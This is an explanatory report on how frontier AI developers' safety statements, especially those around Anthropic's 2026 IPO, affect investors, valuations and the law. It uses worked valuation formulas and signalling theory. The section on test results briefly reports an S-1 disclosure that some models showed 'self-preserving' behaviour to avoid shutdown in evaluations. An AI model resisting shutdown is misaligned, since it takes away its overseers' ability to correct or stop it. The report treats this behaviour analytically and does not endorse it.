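# AI developers' public safety claims: their effects on investors and valuations, and the law that governs them

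## Who makes safety statements and who invests on the strength of them

A safety statement is anything an AI developer says in public about the dangers of its systems, its safeguards, its safety plans or the pace of its work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often make such statements in technical reports, blog posts and interviews. Two of these companies made the largest share offerings on record, SpaceX in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. Investors read some of the safety statements and may pay more or less for the shares because of them.

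Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, made two very different safety statements 24 days apart. One was in its S-1, filed on 26 October 2026 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. An S-1 is the registration statement, including the prospectus, that a company files before it sells shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the document's 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Length alone is weak evidence of danger, though. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the risk sections of several technology companies and finds 69.8 thousand words in Anthropic's and 15.6 thousand in Meta's, but the second longest, at 50.4 thousand, belongs to Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers.

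The other statement came on 19 November, the first day of trading, when anyone with a brokerage account could first buy the shares. In a message that the Hindustan Times printed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The law required Anthropic to file the S-1 before the offering, and the company can be sued over material errors in it. No rule required Amodei to publish his message.

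### Five kinds of safety statement

It helps to sort safety statements into five kinds, according to what would show them wrong. The examples below come from Anthropic because its listing produced all five kinds within five weeks.

A statement of *present fact* describes the company's current situation, such as whether a safeguard exists or an incident has happened. Anthropic states in the S-1 that it has guardrails and trusted access programmes to block misuse of its models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Someone with access to the company could check today whether these exist, but would need to test the guardrails to find out how well they work.

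A *test result* reports what a system did under set conditions. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that some models had shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid shutdown. Developers look for such behaviour in staged evaluations, and what the results mean depends on the model, the scenario and the number of runs. The article's one-line account omits these details, so readers cannot tell whether the behaviour was common or appeared only rarely in a contrived situation.

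An *opinion* is a judgement that no single measurement can settle. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, before he rang the opening bell, that an "obsession with safety" had been in Anthropic's "DNA from the start". That is an opinion, but it implies facts that a critic could investigate, such as how much the company spends on safety and who can overrule a launch.

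With a *plan or promise*, a developer says what it will do. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the first long stage of building one, by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment (the work of making a model's behaviour match its developer's intentions). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists the delay among the news about the shares. This plan has a date, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps to it. The promise of 19 November has no date, and Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough. That promise is also hard to square with the S-1. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as committing Anthropic to little more than having outside evaluators inside the company, so that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, a condition that Amodei's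 message did not include.

A *forecast or warning* concerns what may happen, including things outside the developer's control. The phrase about catastrophic or existential risks is a warning, and it is about as hard to refute as a statement can be, because it can be true even if no catastrophe ever happens. A forecast that gives a number and a year is much easier to refute. The difference between a warning and a test result can be small. For example, "models could resist shutdown" is a warning, while "some of our models have resisted shutdown in tests" is a test result.

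A single remark often combines several kinds of statement. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a television interview from the day of the listing, in which Amodei compared AI progress to a car that could now do 200 miles an hour and said of his company's approach, "Maybe let's only drive at 90". The remark contains a statement of present fact (Anthropic is already going slower than it could), an opinion (90 is a sensible speed) and at least the outline of a plan for the effort saved. Anyone checking the remark has to start with the statement of fact and ask which training runs or releases the company has slowed.

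### How money reaches a developer

The most visible route is the sale of listed shares, which begins with an initial public offering (IPO). Banks known as underwriters buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors. Anthropic first marketed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, then raised both the number of shares and the price. In its pricing notice of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) gave the final terms as 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion. The underwriters also used an option to buy another 147 million shares. In its closing notice, Anthropic (2026) reported $93.5 billion from the enlarged offering and another $26.0 billion from a private placement, a sale of non-voting shares at the same price to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Press reports give the sum raised as $81.3 billion, $93.5 billion, $107.3 billion or $119.5 billion,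 depending on whether they count the option and the placement.

Some of the money raised in an offering may go to existing shareholders instead of the company. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised in its offering. The remaining sum, just under $2 billion, went to its seven co-founders, who sold 23.6 million of their own shares. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Dario Amodei therefore sold shares in the same week he made his promise. Once trading starts, investors buy shares from each other and the company gets none of the money, although a high share price makes later fundraising cheaper and makes it easier to pay staff in shares.

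*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares in its IPO for retail investors (private individuals). *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that existing backers had priority for the rest, and that demand was nearly seven times the supply. FTSE Russell plans to add Anthropic to its Russell 1000 index after the close on 11 December. Funds that track the index would buy the shares because the index includes them, regardless of any safety statement.

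These shareholders cannot vote to drop a safety promise. Anthropic explains on the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a single share held by a founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and that an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A holder of the ordinary Class A shares who thinks caution costs too much can do little except sell.

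Other developers are funded by a listed parent company. Alphabet funds Google's models from a business that mostly sells advertising, so anyone who buys its shares to invest in the models also invests in the advertising. Investors can also get exposure to a developer through listed companies that hold a stake in it but do not control it. Amazon and Google, for example, each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to figures in The Tech Portal.

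Private companies sell new shares in funding rounds, to investors they select and at a negotiated price. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, and OpenAI said it was worth $852 billion after a round in March. Both figures appear in the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. A company's official valuation then stays the same until the next deal, even if the company publishes an alarming test result in the meantime.

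Anthropic has also borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later. Until then, the company records them as debt, which grows as the shares the lenders will receive rise in value. The accounts treat that growth as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. This is the main reason Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Its operating result, which excludes these revaluations, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. thezvi counts $72 billion of revaluations in the first-half accounts and recommends treating the notes as if they had already converted. A reader who thinks the company spent the $104 billion will badly misjudge how much financial pressure it is under to cut corners on safety.

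In the remaining routes, the money goes to people who already own shares. In an employee tender offer, the company or an investor it approves offers to buy staff shares at a fixed price during a set period. A secondary sale is any sale of existing shares by an employee or investor. Before Anthropic listed, some holders of early stakes marketed them through special purpose vehicles, which are shell companies that own the shares. The buyer gets a claim on the shell and may have no direct dealings with the developer, so much of what the buyer knows may come from public statements. After a company lists, lock-up agreements usually bar employees and other existing holders from selling for fixed periods. Under Anthropic's agreements, up to 303 million shares become available for sale on 15 December, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026).

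### Price, valuation and fully diluted valuation

The share price is what one share last sold for. Valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares, and the difficulty lies in choosing the number. The narrow count takes shares outstanding, those that exist today. A fully diluted valuation adds the shares that people have a right to receive later, such as employees' options and restricted shares. For Anthropic at the offer price, the two counts give:

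- on shares outstanding, $83 × roughly 13.3 billion shares ≈ $1.1 trillion
- fully diluted, $83 × roughly 18.1 billion shares ≈ $1.5 trillion

Comparing a valuation based on the fully diluted share count with a later one based only on shares outstanding can make a company's value appear to fall further than it did. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* puts the company's value at close to $2 trillion on its first day and around $1 trillion on 24 November, a fall of about half, but gives the fall in the share price as 31 per cent. The $2 trillion figure fits the fully diluted count, while the $1 trillion figure fits only shares outstanding. Any claim that a safety statement "wiped out" some sum needs to be checked for the same mismatch in share counts.

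Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. The main US indexes fell to seven-month lows on the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares first closed below $83 on 24 November, at $81.91, and touched $73.85 a day later. By the close on 4 December they had risen to $126.00, which *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) converts to a value of about $1.66 trillion on the narrow count. If the ratio between the two counts has held since the offering, the fully diluted figure is about $2.3 trillion.

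### Who is listed and who is private

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | What an outside investor can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Shares in the developer itself |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Listed since June 2026 | Shares in a group that also runs a rocket business |
| Alphabet | Listed | Shares in Google's parent, which also holds a stake in Anthropic |
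| Meta | Listed since 2012 | Shares in a social media group |
| Microsoft | Listed | Shares in a software group, which also bought into Anthropic's placement |
| OpenAI | Private; no listing planned before 2027 | Private rounds and secondary sales |
| Mistral (France) | Private as of September 2025 | Private rounds and secondary sales |
| Zhipu (China) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Shares in the developer itself |
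| MiniMax (China) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Shares in the developer itself |

News reports often call Anthropic the first frontier developer to go public, which leaves out xAI, which came to market as part of SpaceX five months earlier, and the two smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI has filed for a listing confidentially, so the SEC can review a draft that the public cannot see. Anthropic did the same on 1 June, and its risk factors became public almost five months later. For now, people who invest in OpenAI have no published prospectus to compare with its executives' statements.

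Three bodies of law can apply to a statement such as Amodei's promise. Securities law governs what people say in connection with selling or trading investments. Its main fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers both private and listed companies, but the duty to publish a prospectus with risk factors arises when a company offers its shares to the public. AI safety statutes such as California's require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, regardless of who owns the company. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, so a product page that makes a false claim about safeguards can violate it even if no investor reads the page.

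## How a safety statement can raise or lower a company's value

A share is a claim on the cash that a company will have left over for its owners in future years. A safety statement changes the share's value if it changes how much cash investors expect, when they expect it, or how likely they think it is to stop altogether. If investors already believed the statement before the developer made it, the price should not move.

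### The valuation formula

A short formula puts this into numbers:

V = CF / (r − g + h)

V is the valuation. CF is next year's cash flow, the money left for shareholders after the company has paid its costs and made its investments. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and bearing risk. The growth rate, g, is how fast the cash flow rises each year. The hazard rate, h, is the yearly probability of an event that ends the cash flow. An event that only cuts the cash flow counts in proportion to the cut, so a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing half of it adds about 1 percentage point to h.

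A hypothetical company with a cash flow of $10 billion, a discount rate of 10 per cent, growth of 4 per cent and a hazard rate of 2 per cent is worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.04 + 0.02) = $125 billion. If safety work halves the hazard rate, the value rises to 10 / 0.07 = $142.9 billion, a gain of 14 per cent. If the same work also delays every cash flow by a year, investors discount that value by another year, to 142.9 / 1.10 = $129.9 billion, which is still 4 per cent more than the original value. A one-year delay with no fall in the hazard rate reduces the value to 125 / 1.10 = $113.6 billion, a loss of 9 per cent.

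A year's delay pays for itself if it lowers the hazard rate, h, to 1.27 per cent or less. An investor who hears of a delay therefore needs to estimate how much safer it will make the company, which is much harder to find out than how long the delay will last.

Adding h to the discount rate is a shortcut. *Bankruptcy Risk in Discounted Cash Flow Equity Valuation* gives the exact method, which divides one plus the interest rate by the chance of survival. With a 4 per cent interest rate and a 2 per cent chance of failure, the yearly discount factor is 1.04 / 0.98 = 1.0612, where the shortcut gives 1.06. The exact method gives the company in the example a value of 121.3 before the safety work and 140.6 after it, counting next year's 10 only if the company survives to earn it. The gain is 16 per cent, so the shortcut introduces little error here.

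The assumption that the rates never change matters much more. Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, or $7.8 billion a year, according to thezvi's reading of the S-1. The company was worth $1.66 trillion at the close on 4 December, so the denominator would be less than half a per cent. If r is 10 per cent and h is 2 per cent, Anthropic would have to grow by 11.5 per cent a year for ever, and would eventually be larger than the whole economy. Investors presumably expect some years of very fast growth followed by slower growth. An analyst would value the fast years one at a time and use the formula only for the years after that.

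The hazard rate can also change over time. *Valuation of Cash Flows with Time-Varying Cessation Risk* (Saha and Malkiel, 2012) shows how to discount cash flows when the risk that they stop varies from year to year, and applies the method to American start-ups. This matters for safety promises, which may cover only the next few models. If the safety work in the example halves h for five years and the risk then returns to 2 per cent, V rises to about 130 instead of 142.9. The formula also leaves out the company's existing cash and its freedom to change plans as it learns more.

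### Six channels

Each line of the table below changes the starting example, with its V of 125, by a modest and invented amount.

| Channel | Term it mainly moves | Invented change | New V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents and lawsuits | h | h falls from 2% to 1.5% | 133.3 |
| Customers' trust | CF, g | CF rises from 10 to 10.5 | 131.3 |
| Delayed releases | Timing of the cash flows | Every cash flow arrives six months later | 119.2 |
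| Safety costs | CF | CF falls from 10 to 9.5 | 118.8 |
| Expected regulation | CF, r | r rises from 10% to 10.5% | 117.6 |
| Barriers to competitors | g | g rises from 4% to 4.5% | 133.3 |

*Accidents and lawsuits.* CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models and that its insurance might not be adequate. Damages that the company can afford reduce CF, while the risk of a disaster that ruins it is part of h. Some of that risk is outside a developer's control. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning in its S-1 that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. Suppose that other companies' accidents account for 0.8 percentage points of the example's 2 per cent hazard rate. Safety work that halves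 the developer's own risk then lowers h only to 1.4 per cent, and V rises to 135.1. A developer therefore has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful, even if it has no wish to hold them back.

*Customers' trust.* Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety, though he was describing his own product (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but also that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Recent sales suggest that customers also care a good deal about other things. thezvi blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly on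 models that users liked less than OpenAI's. Trust may matter most when a company loses it. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

*Delayed releases.* A developer that postpones a model usually keeps selling its old ones, so a delay rarely postpones every cash flow. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth from the pause that AI executives were discussing in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. But Anthropic wrote in the draft prospectus that new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue, and that it must release them continuously to stay at the frontier. Even if the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November pushed back every future cash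 flow by six weeks, it would take only about 1.1 per cent off V. The loss would be greater if customers moved to a rival in the meantime and stayed there, because that would lower CF or g permanently.

*Safety costs.* In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said that they compete for funds with computing power and staff, but it did not disclose how much it spends on them. The nearest published figure is for one sample week in July, when safety work took about 6 per cent of its research computing. In the worked example, safety work that halves h would raise V as long as it took less than 12.5 per cent of the company's cash flow each year. If the company spent 12.5 per cent and the work achieved nothing, V would fall by 12.5 per cent.

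*Expected regulation.* A safety warning that persuades officials to act could reduce a company's cash flow. Government actions have already reduced Anthropic's sales, or at least put them at risk. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and in June the Department of Commerce put export restrictions on two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports these events, citing Anthropic's draft prospectus.

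Regulation may also move the discount rate. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk into themes and measured how strongly each American share reacts to unexpected news on each theme. Only one of the four themes tested was reliably linked to returns. The shares most exposed to it earned about half a per cent a month more than the least exposed, after adjustment for standard risks. This theme is labelled misinformation, but its peaks came mostly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act. Shen interprets this to mean that these shares do badly when policy is unclear, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. If so, a safety statement that made future rules easier to predict would lower the discount rate. However, Shen formed this interpretation after seeing the results, and did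 not test the theme closest to most safety statements, failures of AI systems.

Rules that every developer must follow can still help the largest ones by creating barriers to competitors. If compulsory testing costs 1 a year, it takes a tenth of the cash flow of a company that earns 10 and the whole cash flow of a company that earns 1. The large company may recover the cost through faster growth or higher prices once smaller rivals have left. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that a reputation for safety might create "a wall or a moat" even without new rules, by drawing investors and chip suppliers towards the biggest companies.

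### Why a warning of danger can raise a valuation

The ability that makes a model dangerous is often one that customers will pay for. According to the Ukrainian news report *CEO Anthropic розкрив ризики ШІ та підходи до безпечного використання моделей*, published by Delo.ua, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, has said that a model that can help make a biological weapon can usually help make vaccines too. Hacking is similar. In spring 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in operating systems. A business that needs software written or repaired could conclude that Mythos was very good with code.

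Such a warning tends to raise both g and h, and the valuation rises if g increases by more than h. Suppose a warning convinces investors that the company in the example will grow by 6 per cent a year and has a hazard rate of 3 per cent. V becomes 10 / (0.10 − 0.06 + 0.03) = 142.9, the same value as when safety work halved the hazard rate. If the same warning adds only half a point to growth, V drops to 117.6. The effect depends heavily on how much investors already knew about what the model could do.

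Critics have for years accused developers of using warnings about AI to advertise their products. In 2023, after hundreds of executives and researchers had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, the linguist Emily Bender said that such talk "makes the product seem more powerful". The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) quotes her alongside Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, who said that models such as GPT-4 had improved only incrementally. On their account, the danger was mostly imaginary, so the warnings advertised capabilities that the products did not have.

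*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a Straits Times opinion column about Anthropic's Mythos announcement, calls the company's evidence unsettling but describes its presentation as a sales pitch. The column compares the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. OpenAI later released GPT-2, and little followed apart from more curiosity about the company. The column also cites research going back to the 1940s on why an argument persuades sceptical people better if it admits its weaknesses. If this is right, a true warning can also work as an advertisement.

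Other critics think the warnings are meant for governments. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules of their industry to their own advantage. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker that sides with Sacks, quotes the accusation. It also says that he had called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries a few months earlier, and that he objected to how severe and how close Anthropic made them sound. Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, similarly thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage regulation, control what it looks like and so prevent competition.

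These critics have different regulations in mind. Sacks says that Amodei wants a government agency to approve models before release. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal centre that tests AI models, points out that the companies have not asked for more oversight from that centre and prefer to choose their own evaluators. An approval agency would keep small rivals out, whereas letting developers choose their evaluators would mainly help them avoid stricter supervision. The alleged capture could therefore change different terms of the formula, depending on which rule the critic means.

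The developers deny the motive. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training. In November 2025, Amodei answered the charge of "safety theatre" by saying that people can already check some of what Anthropic says, that the rest depends on the future, and that the company will not always be right.

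*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* offers a fuller defence. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. It also says that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic, and that several people gave up or risked valuable shares to leave AI companies and warn the public. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that companies did not invent it, but weaker evidence about why a company publishes a particular warning in a particular week, with a video and a list of approved customers. If investors believe a warning, it affects g and h in the same way whether it is sincere or calculated. Whether they should believe it depends partly on what the speaker gives up or risks by making it, which is the subject of signalling theory.

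### One statement, several companies

When a leading developer says that AI should advance more slowly, the statement also changes what investors expect of the developer's suppliers, customers and rivals. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that chipmakers' shares fell on the morning of 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for such a slowdown, while shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The article notes that oil prices and bond yields were also unsettling the market.

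A chip supplier depends on spending by developers and data-centre owners, so its orders fall if they build less. Suppose a supplier and a large chip buyer both start with the numbers in the worked example, and a slowdown cuts growth from 4 to 3 per cent for both. The supplier also loses a tenth of its cash flow, so its value falls to 9 / 0.09 = 100. The buyer spends less on data centres, which raises its cash flow from 10 to 12 and its value to 12 / 0.09 = 133.3.

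Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big buyers would stop building and "just digest what they have". He compared this with Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. The argument works only if the buyers already have enough capacity to serve their customers. It also depends on a real slowdown, and Luria doubted that one had begun, since no developer had announced a moratorium on training.

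Slower AI progress can postpone competition for software firms. If a better AI model could replace a firm's product, that threat is part of the firm's hazard rate, h. Suppose slower progress lowers h from 5 to 4 per cent for such a firm. With the other numbers unchanged, the firm's value rises from 90.9 to 100. There is little evidence that investors reasoned this way in September. The analyst Dan Ives wrote that software companies, Meta and other model developers could use the extra time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Roytburg gives no software share prices to test the idea.

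Some companies belong to several of these groups. Microsoft buys chips, sells software, trains models and owns shares in Anthropic, so a single statement can raise one part of its value and lower another. A rise in Microsoft's share price after a call for caution does not show which effect was larger.

### What a share price cannot show about extinction

Suppose a model causes a cyberattack so costly that its developer goes bankrupt. The developer's shareholders lose their money, but the stock market keeps operating, and investors who held other shares or had bet against the developer still get paid. Investors therefore have good reason to consider the probability of such a disaster beforehand, and a share price can reflect it through h.

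A company's share price reflects only the shareholders' part of any damage the company causes. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth 125 has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing 1,000 of harm to other people, the expected harm is 10 a year. Its shareholders can expect to lose 1.25 of that, and the other 8.75 falls on the victims, their insurers or the state. A safety measure that removed this risk at a cost of 2 a year would therefore lower the share price, even though it would prevent 10 a year of expected harm.

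The prospect of some upheavals could raise the price of AI shares, provided investors would survive them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50 per cent larger but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household a quarter poorer. AI companies' dividends jump at the same moment, so households pay extra for AI shares beforehand as insurance against losing their wages. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of such a leap, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends in the model and other shares at 13.3 times. If one leap in five ends in extinction, these figures drop to 20.5 and 12.0, because the insurance is worthless in that case. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper and says in his preface that one of its propositions, about whether households would block AI development, is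 wrong. The share prices do not depend on that proposition, but they do depend on numbers that the model assumes, such as how much households dislike risk.

The risk of extinction is different because no investment pays out if everyone dies. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has estimated a probability above 10 per cent that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to Wang and Soni. Read as a risk of extinction and spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1 per cent a year. Adding it to h in the worked example would lower V from 125 to 111.1. But an investor who sells for this reason has to put the money somewhere else, and extinction would make bonds, cash and gold worthless too. If AI does kill everyone, thezvi remarks, Anthropic's stock and its bonds will "perform identically". A bet against the shares is no better as protection, because it pays only if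 other investors take fright while there is still a market.

The risk therefore makes every investment less attractive by about the same proportion, so it gives investors little reason to prefer one to another. It might still raise interest rates, because people who doubt that they have a future have less reason to save for it, and borrowers would have to offer them more. Expected abundance would raise rates too, as Björkegren explains in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), so an investor could not tell from a rise which of the two the market expected. Björkegren studied 47 model releases and found that long-term US bond yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Taken together, the releases had almost no effect. If interest rates already reflect a fear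 of extinction, an analyst who builds r from those rates and then adds the risk to h will count it twice.

Share prices don't capture the benefit to society of reducing extinction risk, which could be very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what share of consumption a planner who cared about everyone would give up to remove the risk, and finds that it can be substantial even when the risk looks almost negligible. Shareholders don't receive that benefit as dividends, so a developer could greatly reduce the risk of extinction and see little change in its share price. For the same reason, a flat share price after a warning of extinction doesn't show that investors disbelieve the warning.

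## Judging whether a safety statement deserves belief

A developer usually knows more about its models than the investors who read its statements, and it may gain if investors overestimate the models' safety or power. Economists have studied informed speakers with a stake in what their audience believes since the 1970s, and three of their results help readers decide how much of a statement to believe.

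### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, applied here to an AI developer, a model's safety is a number, m, that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and that only the developer knows. Investors hear a message from the developer and try to estimate m as closely as possible. The developer wants their estimate to be m + b, where b is its bias, which everyone knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the one it wants.

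Suppose b, the amount by which a developer wants investors to overestimate its model's safety, is 0.1. If investors took exact reports at face value, a developer with a model at 0.5 would report 0.6. Investors would start to subtract 0.1, developers would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove that only reports of rough categories can stay informative. With this bias there can be two categories, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Investors who hear "below 0.3" estimate 0.15, and those who hear "above 0.3" estimate 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants investors to think 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates, so it has no preference. A developer with a safer model prefers the higher category, and one with a less safe model prefers the lower, so neither gains by lying.

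The maximum number of categories is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.25 or more, N is 1, and investors should ignore what the developer says.

A vague word such as "low" may therefore be more honest than an unsupported decimal. Investors also have to judge whether a statement understates or overstates the risk, since a developer may want its models to look safe to customers and formidable to everyone else. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports on a 38-page essay from January in which Amodei warned of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI. Quartz describes the essay as both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement".

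### Costly signals

An action can persuade where words cannot if it is worthwhile only for those whose claim is true. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. An able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Each unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1, and it teaches neither of them anything useful. Suppose employers pay 2 to everyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Able workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1, while less able workers don't because it would cost them 1.5. Employers are therefore right to believe that education indicates ability, and the same holds for any requirement between 1 and 2 units.

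Education works as a signal here because it costs less able people more; a high cost alone would not be enough. Suppose investors would pay $10 billion more for a developer they believed to be careful. Each month of outside testing costs a careful developer $1 billion in lost sales and a careless one $3 billion, because the testers keep finding faults that the careless developer has to repair. Three months of testing would not tell them apart, since the careless developer would spend $9 billion to gain $10 billion. Four months would, because testing would then cost the careless developer $12 billion, more than it could gain, and the careful one only $4 billion. If each month cost both developers $1 billion, no length of testing would separate them.

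The expense of a delay does not prove that a developer is sincere, because a careless developer with the same contracts would lose just as much. Delays are certainly expensive for Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of its latest quarterly revenue, and that it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay for even if business is poor. But the net loss also depends on how a developer uses the time. The hypothetical company worth $125 billion lost 9 per cent of its value if it wasted a year, but made up the loss if it used the year to cut the hazard rate far enough. A delay is therefore cheaper for a developer that has real safety work to do, and investors can learn more from evidence of that work than from the length of the delay.

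### Silence

Developers also choose what to leave out. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under certain conditions nobody can gain by hiding bad news, a result economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers have test scores of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and each can either publish its true score or say nothing. If all of them stay silent, investors assume the average, 30, so the developers with 50 and 40 publish. The average of the rest is now 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too, and then the one with 20. Investors can then work out that the last one has 10.

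The argument assumes that publication is free and that investors know every developer has a score. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops the first assumption. Publishing a test might reveal something useful to rivals or, in AI, to attackers. Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, investors pay 1 for each point, and publication costs 10. (Verrecchia used a bell curve, but the sums are easier this way.) Developers then publish only scores above 20. A developer at exactly 20 would have 10 left after paying to publish, the same amount investors pay for a silent developer, because the unpublished scores average 10.

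In Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), publication is free but investors cannot tell what the firm knows. Suppose one developer in four has never run the test and cannot prove it. With the same range of scores, every developer that scored below 33 stays silent. Half of the silent developers are then untested, with an expected score of 50, and the other half have an average score of about 17, so investors value them all at 33. If half of all developers were untested, scores up to 41 would stay hidden.

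Dye's model fits AI fairly well, because developers often don't know what their models can do. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning in the S-1 that it may discover a model's emergent capabilities only after release. In an amended filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed right away when its model development sped up significantly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Investors cannot treat silence as concealment when the developer may not know the answer, but they can ask whether it ran a particular test. If the developer says yes but withholds the result, its only remaining excuse is Verrecchia's, that publishing it would do harm.

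### Five questions to ask in order

1. Can anyone check the claim, and if so, who, and with what access?
2. What did it cost the developer to make the statement, in sales, secrecy or freedom to act?
3. Would a less safe developer say the same?
4. What happened to the developer's earlier promises?
5. Who gains if people believe it?

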